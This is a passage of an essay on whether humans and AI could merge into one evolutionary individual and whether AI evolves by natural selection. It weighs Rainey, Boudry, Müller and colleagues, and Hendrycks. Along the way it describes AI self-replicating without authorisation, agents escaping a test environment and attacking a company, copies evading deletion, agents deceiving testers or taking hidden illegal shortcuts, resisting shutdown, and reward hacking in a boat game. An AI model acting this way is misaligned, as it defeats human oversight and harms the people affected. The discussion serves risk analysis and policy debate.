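Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they are paired with a particular AI system. People's fitness would then depend on the pairing. He thinks this would come close to a transition, but the pair would still not reproduce as a unit.

In the second arrangement, AI systems would copy themselves, vary and form lineages of their own. They and humans could become partners, as the two microbes did. The same conflicts could arise, and each side would need some way to punish or abandon a partner that exploited it. Mutual benefit alone would not make the partners an individual, and Lo and Zhao's model of mutualism does not assume that partners merge. Merger is also only one possible result. Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels have warned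 of a transition in which evolving AI displaces humans.

In the third arrangement, children inherit AI as part of their upbringing, under a stable rule like the one Rainey proposed in 2023. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. A human–AI pair could give rise to another that resembles it if the AI is replicating or inherited, but not if it is only persistent.

### A family's AI

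Suppose a mother has used the same AI system since childhood. It stores her family's medical history, helps her choose friends and jobs, and has learned her way of settling arguments. When her daughter is born, she gives the child a copy.

The composite here is one person with one copy of the system. It need not think or feel as a single mind, any more than a beehive does. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would make such a composite a cognitive individual as a separate question. The composite reproduces when a child is born and someone copies the system. Rainey suggests that copying from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria. But if only mothers passed on their systems, those given to sons would leave no copies, so selection would do little to remove a version that helped daughters and harmed sons.

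Inheritance is a bigger problem. The daughter's copy of her mother's system will learn from the daughter, and its developer will update it. If these changes replaced a tenth of what was distinctive about the mother's system every year, about 5 per cent would be left after 28 years, when the daughter might have a child of her own. For half to be left, the changes could replace only about 2.5 per cent a year. Because the daughter resembles her mother, she might retrain her system to resemble her mother's, but that resemblance would come from her rather than from the copying.

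Under the breeder's equation, the average would move by 0.005 standard deviations per generation if heritability were 0.05 and parents differed from the average by 0.1 standard deviations. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take 200 generations, or 5,600 years. Rainey's reply to the hammer objection therefore works against him here. AI can adapt to its user much faster than a hammer, which can stay the same for generations. But the more the AI adapts to the daughter, the less it keeps of what her mother passed on.

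Selection among families would also probably not outweigh selection among the AI systems themselves. A version so absorbing that families who use it have 10 per cent fewer children would gradually disappear if it spread only from parent to child. But if it also spread between friends, and its number of users grew 5 per cent faster each year than a rival version's, its user numbers would grow 3.9-fold relative to the rival's over 28 years. The lost births would reduce that figure only to 3.5. The version would lose ground to its rival only if its advantage in winning users were below 0.4 per cent a year.

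The green bacteria posed the same problem, but the experimenters could throw out the wells that had turned green, and no one would be doing the equivalent for humans and AI. The bacteria also went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations would take almost a thousand years. A rule that parents must copy their systems to their children would also have to limit copying from anywhere else, including from the developer. Rainey doubts that the information families pass on could ever be free of outside influence, and he worries that governments or religious groups would use it to manipulate people. That influence is also a problem for his theory, because a change that a government or a company makes to everyone's system at once is not selection among families.

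### A business that has offspring

Companies might avoid some of these difficulties. At present they vary and compete but seldom reproduce. A restaurant chain may open hundreds of similar branches, but the head office does the copying, so the chain grows without its branches reproducing. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit and train new staff. The new firm could then reproduce in the same way.

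Schönfeldt develops the idea in a short paper with preliminary results, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He argues that most businesses can't currently replicate regularly because training people and transferring an organisation's structure cost too much. AI agents would make both cheaper, and successful firms would leave more descendants. The process could begin without anyone intending to merge humans with AI, since the owners would only be trying to expand their firms.

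Compared with the family's AI, a firm could reproduce in months, and it could copy its software exactly. The weak point is the staff, whom a new firm would hire from the general population rather than inherit from its parent. Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes that live in and on people, which would evolve as a unit with their hosts only if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up none later. Employees can also leave for a rival, so they are not tied to a firm's reproduction as mitochondria are tied to a cell's. The firm's way of working would be the main thing to evolve, with people selected to fit it.

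This is still the more plausible of the two cases, because it needs no new law and firms already have a motive to try it. It might produce businesses that evolve and include people as parts, but those people would still have children independently of the firm.

### Technology as symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sees merger as a general part of evolution. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he holds that random mutation and natural selection are only half of the story. The other half is symbiogenesis, Margulis's idea that organisms combine to form more complex ones, and he sees AI as the latest stage of this process. Bownds (2026), summarising his account, compares adding AI to human thought with the change from free-living microbes to the complex cell, and adds that people already live among larger intelligences,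 such as corporations, religions and markets.

The idea that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual has much in its favor. The complex cell arose from a merger that changed the history of life. People and their technology already depend on each other, since machines need people to build and run them and a large population could not feed itself without machines. Anyone who thinks of evolution only as a fight will expect humans and AI to be rivals, and may overlook arrangements that benefit both.

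Agüera y Arcas has supported his view with computer experiments that have turned out to be weaker evidence than they seemed. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported on a "soup" of short random strings of code. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as one program and separated them again. Eventually some strings began to copy themselves and took over the soup. Complexity Digest's lecture announcement, *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025), described this artificial life as evolving through merger instead of random mutation and selection.

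Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, have since tested that claim in *BFF* (2026). The soup went through 5 million programs on average before a self-copier appeared, while choosing strings completely at random took 29 million. But random choice took only 450,000 when about half of the symbols in each string were working instructions. When the researchers stopped the soup from building long strings out of strings it had already combined, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The researchers still think combining genes is powerful in biology, but they do not consider the soup a good model of it. The case for the origin of mitochondria rests on genetic evidence, so these results do not affect it.

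A symbiosis can also be close without producing an individual. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposes designing social systems of humans and AI, with institutions to manage cooperation and conflict between them. That sounds much more like a society than a cell. If the paper is right, AI may bring about a major transition in the broad 1995 sense, and people could take part in it without becoming parts of anything that reproduces.

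### What would merger cost the human partner?

Rainey writes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition in individuality. Chromosomes restrict when genes can copy themselves, and most cells in an animal's body will never contribute to the next generation. The partners that formed the complex cell lost different amounts of autonomy. The archaeon's descendant became the control centre, while the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply power. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the human-AI composite regardless of where its parts came from.

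*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre of information. Which partner became subordinate would depend on the arrangement. In the family case, the AI would get a new copy only when a human had a child, so it would be subordinate, like the mitochondrion in a cell, at least at first. In the business case, the AI would carry what the firm passes on, and the people would be replaceable. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the system.

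Hochberg is less worried. He said such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But complexity and stability are properties of the whole, so we can infer little from them about what happens to the parts. Mitochondria are successful by the standard of fitness, since they live in almost every complex cell on Earth. A human population that grew larger under AI direction would be successful by the same standard, whatever its members thought of their lives.

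A person who can switch off an AI system, replace it or raise a child without it has kept the independence that mitochondria lost. Rainey's imagined law would immediately take away much of that independence. He expects the law would eventually become unnecessary, because selection would make people and their devices dependent on each other. Selection might take thousands of years to do this, but people can become dependent within a lifetime if they never learn to manage without the device.

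## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

In one of Rainey's routes to a merger, AI systems would copy themselves, vary and form lineages. Many predictions that AI will displace people depend on the same process. Parts of AI development already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differential fitness and heredity. Meeting these conditions does not by itself make a population dangerous, since dog breeding meets them too. The dispute is mostly about what else an evolving population needs before it becomes dangerous, and how close AI is to having it.

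### What varies and what passes on

Models' weights are the obvious candidate for an evolving population. A set of weights is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Developers make variants by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They can also add an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour, or merge several models by combining their weights. Each variant keeps much of what its parent models learned, so there is heredity. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can make variants. People download and build on some of these far more than others.

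Prompts can evolve too. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes systems such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve a language model's written instructions through repeated variation and selection. Another project, AutoML-Zero, rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations.

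The unit of selection can also be an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on standard sets of programming problems. The scores largely determine which agents become parents. Since the agents write code, an agent that scores better may also be better at improving its descendants.

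Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts a single set of weights step by step to reduce a model's errors, so there is no population in which some variants leave more copies than others. An AI system that improved itself without leaving copies would not be evolving either. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* (2022) recalls a meeting at which the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The article replies that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. But natural selection does not require unaided replication. Wheat relies on farmers to sow it, and a virus needs a cell's machinery to copy itself, yet both evolve.

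What counts as the population is less clear for a commercial chatbot. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that one AI system may call up dozens of specialised models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Drexler holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems face no struggle to survive. This is a good reason not to think of a chatbot as an animal, but it doesn't rule out evolution, because selection can also act on parts of organisms, such as genes.

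### More or less Darwinian

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith compares such cases by treating the features that matter to selection as dimensions of what he calls a Darwinian space, in which every population has a position. Paradigm cases have plenty of variation, reliable but imperfect copying, and a smooth fitness landscape, in which a small change to an organism usually makes a small difference to its fitness. Other cases are marginal. Empires may grow at different rates because of their own strengths, but they have no clear moments of reproduction, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

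Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. One of the framework's dimensions is copying fidelity. After proofreading and repair, complex cells generally make no more than one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. In a genome of three billion letters, that is at most about one mutation in every three copies. Computers can copy more accurately, because a program can compare a copy with the original and start again if they differ. Copying errors are therefore unlikely to supply much of the variation in AI, so most of it has to come from further training or deliberate changes.

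Those changes can be large. A new flagship model may have a different architecture and freshly trained weights, and so inherit little directly from the previous one. Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps, because a big random change to a working organism is likely to do harm. Engineers can take bigger steps because they partly understand what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to aircraft design, which relied on knowledge of aerodynamics as well as trial and error. But the size of the step depends on the unit. A hobbyist's fine-tune of a published model is much closer to biological descent than the replacement of one flagship by the next.

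In a paradigm case of natural selection, traits pass only from parents to offspring, and the lines of descent form a branching tree. AI developers constantly borrow from one another, so traits also pass between lineages. Suppose two lineages of models have equal numbers of copies, and one acquires a feature that makes it grow 10 per cent faster in each round. Without borrowing, its share of the copies rises from 50 to 87 per cent in 20 rounds. If the other lineage adopts the feature after five rounds, the first lineage's share stops at 62 per cent, while the feature spreads to every model in both.

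Boudry and Friederich take such borrowing as a sign that natural selection explains less. They are right if the question is which company's models will win. But the feature has still spread because it helped the models that had it to multiply, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does when it passes between strains of bacteria. Someone worried about a particular trait would therefore get little comfort from learning that several lineages share it.

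Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers use it to choose what to change and which results to keep, and the second choice matters more. For example, a program can make random changes to a thousand prompts while a person still decides what counts as a good prompt.

Godfrey-Smith also considers how much an individual's success depends on its own features. A model may gain users because it works well or because a phone maker installs it as the default. Where contracts decide which models spread, the models' own features matter less, so selection has less effect.

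### Who controls the copying?

Biologists usually distinguish domesticated from undomesticated animals by whether humans control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI counts as domesticated. People at OpenAI decided which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild with other language models and leave slightly altered copies of itself, one of which became GPT-5.

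Human control does not guarantee a safe result. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. People can also select without a plan. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Customers who switch from one chatbot to another are practising unconscious selection.

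A domestic animal that escapes and breeds on its own has gone feral, and people no longer control which of its descendants breed. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. Natural selection would follow only if its copies also differed in ways that affected how well they spread.

Boudry and Friederich also describe how an intelligent AI system could plan its own evolution. It might design several successors, test them and keep the one it preferred. People would have lost control, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think this selection would be any blinder than selective breeding. Biologists' knowledge of parasites and bacteria would then be a poor guide to the outcome.

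### The case for "evolvable AI"

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that AI will soon evolve out of human control. *Evolvable AI*, their April 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, calls human-controlled selection the breeder scenario and uncontrolled selection the ecosystem scenario. In the ecosystem scenario nobody sets the standard of success, so variants that persist and spread become common, whatever else they do.

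Experiments show that this can happen in a computer. More than thirty years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News, some programs became parasites that skipped computationally demanding copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had not set any of these behaviours as a goal. In Avida, a later platform, researchers rewarded programs for solving logic problems, and contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.

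Tierra's programs could reproduce from the start because Ray had designed them to. Current AI systems mostly depend on people to reproduce, but Müller and colleagues think that some research is moving closer to an ecosystem, and they count the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming problems its agents must solve, and so still determine which agents have offspring, and because none of the agents reproduces in the wild. This seems correct for the current system, but it would no longer be if agents began to earn their own computing resources, because their survival would then not depend on a test that somebody had written.

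Müller and colleagues also argue that AI could evolve much faster than organisms. When fine-tuning changes a model's weights, every later copy starts with the change, whereas the children of a woman who learns Spanish must still learn it for themselves. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. AI could also borrow ready-made functions, as bacteria do when they pick up a resistance gene from a different lineage instead of waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model might predict what it needed to survive, then find code that provided it.

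Boudry and Friederich use some of these facts to show that AI is a marginal case of natural selection. Large steps, borrowing and foresight make a process less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense, but they can also make adaptation faster. A population of AI systems might therefore fit the biological model badly and still change too quickly for people to manage.

Müller and colleagues do not find the comparison with domestication reassuring. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for larger ears, and neither trait helps the cow or the plant escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what allows people to control other species. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that although these computers now far outplay any grandmaster, they are no harder to control. But skill at chess is useful only for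 chess, whereas general skill at writing software and operating computers could help a system get round restrictions, even if it also needed a reason to try.

Once AI systems had escaped, efforts to delete them would select for those that are hardest to detect. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies had a variation that made them elusive, and each clean-up deleted 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the elusive ones. After two clean-ups only about 910 copies would remain, but 810 of them would be elusive, up from 0.1 per cent of the population to 89 per cent. If the survivors multiplied, the same method would be much less effective. Boudry accepts this part of the argument, noting in Quillette that centuries of effort have eradicated very few infectious diseases. Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been eradicated.

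He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. Domesticated AI systems would help hunt the feral ones. The precedent is imperfect because most computer viruses don't evolve. Defenders have mainly faced human ingenuity, and an opponent that varied and adapted without a programmer would be a new problem for them.

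### Would it be a major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution, a possible "Life 2.0". They point out that AI systems are becoming more complex, that adapters and merges provide new forms of inheritance, and that teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledge that AI has not yet crossed two thresholds: people still maintain the systems, and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

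The press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses stronger language. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls it inevitable that AI development will draw on the power of evolution, and Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or dominate humans "if we fail to act". They regard some use of evolution in AI as unavoidable, but they are campaigning to prevent the transition.

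Brooks agrees that AI already meets the minimal conditions for evolution, but he doubts that it is a major evolutionary transition yet. In an article republished as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), he notes that life has gone through only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Ordinary evolution also produces growing complexity and new ways of organising information on a smaller scale, so finding them in AI does not show that a change comparable to the origin of DNA is under way. He thinks a new realm of intelligent life would count as a major transition, as would a human–machine symbiosis that created a new kind of individual.

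Müller and colleagues want to interrupt evolution by acting on its conditions, though their proposed controls don't depend on calling the process "evolution". They would restrict replication by requiring a person to approve any action an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. They would control heredity by treating variants as genetic material, recording where each adapter and merged model came from and reviewing it. They would use routine tests for deception to change which traits are selected. They also propose licences, staged releases and audits.

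The press release says that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete. This follows from the clean-up calculations, in which partial control favours whatever evades it. No government could fully achieve such control today, because people around the world already have copies of published weights and can modify them without permission.

### The exchange of July 2026

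Boudry summarized his objections in a letter to the journal, titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argued that the authors had overstated how close it was.

Much of the disagreement concerns those published weights. Müller and colleagues had argued in April that the comparison with domestication assumes a central authority, whereas users, hobbyists and competing firms all copy and alter models. These people and firms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Müller and colleagues see this as closer to ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies in his longer essay that it still looks like husbandry, because thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and their differing tastes made the breeds diverge. He counts even a criminal who selects AI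 for attacking computers as a breeder, though a bad one.

Boudry is right about the classification, since people still decide which variants to copy, but this shows less about human control than he suggests. People can make each of these choices without anyone controlling the overall result. If a laboratory finds a fault in a model and trains it away, for example, others can go on copying the older version, and nobody has the power to withdraw it.

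Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even careful breeding could go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times daily. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. But unlike a fault in one puppy, a fault in a model is present in every copy from the first day.

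On how soon the danger might arrive, the paper cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and sometimes without authorisation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that models' success rate in controlled tests of self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautions that models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

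Müller and colleagues accept that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but say it would allow a shift to the ecosystem scenario. That shift would require copies to survive for many generations, differ from one another and pass on their differences. A system that copies itself perfectly and never changes resembles the computer viruses at the margin of Godfrey-Smith's space. Still, the results weaken Boudry's case that ferality is a distant prospect, because domestication is supposed to prevent reproduction without human help.

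A reader of Boudry's essay objected that people had already lost control of AI, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that people can lose control of what AI systems do, but for people to lose control of how these systems evolve, the escaped agents would also have to leave modified descendants, some of which spread better than others.

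Müller and colleagues' broadest argument is the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where harm could be serious or irreversible. Since experts disagree about AI and some expect society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear energy, and says this opposition led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule that covers only irreversible catastrophes.

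Precaution is an argument about how to act while we don't know whether AI is close to evolving by itself, and here the two sides hold similar views. Boudry thinks it plausible that self-replicating agents will get loose at some point, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

### Measuring the risk

A ban of that kind would need a way to tell which systems it covered. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem is too vague for regulators to use. They propose that developers of agents assess five properties:

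- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging its parts
- what selects among the variants, for example test scores, market success or the ability to avoid detection
- what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots.

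Any one of these properties may be harmless. A coding assistant that keeps notes, revises its own instructions and uses a browser has several of them, but if it cannot start another copy of itself, it has no descendants. Rana and Singh are concerned with systems in which the properties combine into a working evolutionary loop. They cite recent research on an agent that can refine its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. The results of a safety test done before such a run may no longer apply by the end.

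They would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Developers could release a system only if it had passed shutdown tests set in advance and could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke.

Despite the title, most of these are rules that a system either meets or breaks, and Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. One possible measure is an equivalent of the average number of new infections each case causes, which epidemiologists use. For AI, this would be the average number of surviving copies each copy leaves. If that average were 0.9, a thousand escaped copies would dwindle to about 350 after ten rounds of copying, while at 1.1 they would grow to about 2,600. A laboratory success rate does not give this figure, because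 it leaves out how quickly people would find and delete the copies.

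## Would selection make AI systems selfish?

The best-known prediction about selection among AI systems is that it would spread selfish traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among firms and militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. He adds that the mechanisms that lead animals and people to help one another would not reliably protect humans from far more capable AI.

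### Why competition would matter

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, explains the effect of competition with a story. Many companies use AI agents and adapt them to their own work. Most forbid their agents to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. These agents behave like the others almost all the time, but they can take an illegal shortcut when it is profitable and nobody is watching. On average they earn their owner slightly more, so they spread.

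The advantage need not be large. If agents with the weaker rule spread 2 per cent faster each month than the rest, their share of the market would grow from 5 per cent to half in just over twelve years. Courts and regulators would have time to react, so the argument is strongest for behaviour they cannot detect.

The companies also give up supervision a little at a time. Managers check their agents' work carefully at first, then less as months pass without a mistake, because checking costs money. Later they set broad goals, such as running a marketing campaign, and let the agents control bank accounts and hire staff. Nobody wants to lose control, but each step makes sense for the company that takes it, and a company that refused would fall behind its rivals.

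Hendrycks thinks developers have been making the same trade for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse. These examples are good evidence that competition favours performance over transparency, but weaker evidence that it favours selfishness, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more inclined to promote itself.

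### What counts as selfish?

Hendrycks relies mainly on biology to argue that selection favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. By one estimate, infanticide causes a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon be outcompeted. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

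Hendrycks does not assume that AI systems would mean any harm. Suppose a company has one AI system that it can easily switch off and another that it has built into its daily operations. If the company has to cut costs, it will probably switch off the first and keep the second. Systems that are hard to remove would therefore become more common even if none of them wanted to survive.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed, or if it helps engineers build better systems that people understand less well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans.

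Under this broad definition, any machine useful enough to replace a worker is selfish, including the power loom that replaced weavers. This makes it easy to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because a machine can meet the definition without having the traits that could lead to catastrophe. Those traits are deception, resistance to being switched off and the pursuit of power. Hendrycks argues that they would help a system spread, but so would being useful, accurate and cheap. Which traits matter most depends on who or what is selecting.

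### Would altruism protect people?

Reciprocity, kinship and selection between groups can all sustain helpful behaviour, and Hendrycks considers whether each would extend to humans.

Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them, and he expects people to have just as little to offer advanced AI systems. He points out that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. If an AI system also thought a million times faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second the person took.

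Kinship would probably make matters worse. AI systems would have much more in common with one another than with humans, so any favouritism towards relatives would leave people out. Hendrycks says that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI, and that people would not want AI to treat them the way humans treat cows.

Groups whose members help one another may outcompete groups whose members do not. But once humans contributed nothing, a group of only AI systems would do better than one that also included humans. Hendrycks compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. Members of a group who cooperate with one another can also be hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

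A more hopeful possibility is that very intelligent systems would discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, all three would have only a 34 per cent chance of being true together. For example, he says, an AI system that became a utilitarian and tried to maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

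These arguments show that people should not count on altruism appearing in AI systems by itself. Selection could still favor systems that help humans, since people can partly set the conditions that reward helping.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks wants people to change which AI systems succeed. One way is to reward good behaviour in training, though systems often find loopholes. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent learned to circle the same three targets for points. It crashed into other boats and caught fire but still outscored agents that followed the course. Hendrycks also suggests training systems to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate, so that no single theory decides everything.

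He doubts that training could remove deception from a system that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road, and an AI system might likewise behave differently during tests. He therefore proposes adding an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions whatever the agent's goals, along with tools for inspecting a system's internals.

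His institutional remedies include government regulation and an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AI systems and humans that would stop any one system from seizing power. He accepts that this would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI systems in the alliance turned against people.

Hendrycks thinks a combination of imperfect safeguards is the best hope. If three independent safeguards each caught 80 per cent of dangerous systems, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three. But a system that was good at hiding its faults might get past several safeguards at once, which would make the combination much less effective.

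He ends by recommending that people support safety research and that companies and countries cooperate, if they can, to remove the competitive pressure. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. For the same reason, he thinks developers should avoid building systems that can suffer or would deserve rights.

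### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He defines it broadly enough to include breeding when he argues that it applies to AI, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on lions and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would reproduce. Dogs evolved under selection too, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Developers can likewise discard AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

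Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that people choosing AI systems are not really free if their company must pick the most competitive system to survive. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction does not affect whether selection occurs, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits spread.

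They have the better argument on this point. Competition may leave a company little freedom, but what it must do to survive depends on its customers and the law. If customers want obedient assistants and can recognise them, competition will favour obedience.

Boudry and Friederich also warn against confusing selfish genes with selfish animals. "Selfish gene" is the biologist Richard Dawkins's metaphor for a gene that spreads because of its effects, and such a gene can build an unselfish animal. The genes for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears have spread because people find the ears cute. We could describe these genes as manipulating breeders, but the dog would not be selfish. Similarly, a model's weights might spread to millions of computers because they produce a docile assistant.

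### Dogs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

No single person decides what a market will produce in the way a dog breeder decides what to breed for. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that companies may together produce something none of them intended, but reply that competition has not made other dangerous technologies less safe.

Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and a disaster can destroy an airline's reputation or business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even including accidents.

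Hendrycks also admires aviation's safety record. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in two decades, and he wants governments to regulate AI in a similar way. Both sides therefore accept that a competitive industry can become safer when customers and regulators reward safety. But Hendrycks adds that aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from crashes. People could not learn from AI in the same way if the first serious failure were catastrophic.

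Airline passengers also bear the risk themselves, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. But a company that uses an AI agent to mislead its competitors might profit while others are harmed. Consumer demand would then favour the deceptive agent, and only the law or public pressure would discourage its use.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general AI system could cause harm in many more ways. Developers also have a poor understanding of how their models work. But Boudry later reminded Müller and colleagues that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. Some of the breeders' experiments did go wrong; for example, some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why ignorance would favour selfishness in particular.

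Ignorance alone would probably lead to all kinds of errors. But people would end up selecting for an error if it made them more likely to copy the system. Being poisonous does not help a potato plant once the farmer finds out. An AI system that conceals a fault might pass a test that a more honest system would fail, and developers would then copy the faulty one.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. But they argue that this assumes the system is already selfish, so it doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, deception would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they saw no compelling reason to expect that. They set aside a separate argument for dangerous AI, that a system with almost any goal has a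 reason to avoid being switched off, so their reply is not a general case that AI is safe.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about uncontrolled selection. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a walled "Robotic Park" in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of this contest would produce machines that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They cannot rule out that someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems might escape by accident.

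### The Price equation

Both sides argue mostly by analogy. Hendrycks invokes the Price equation, a general description of how traits change under selection, but does not use it to calculate anything. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) develops a model that shows which assumptions lead to which results.

Harris, who works at University College London, begins with the Price equation:

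Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E(z′ − z)

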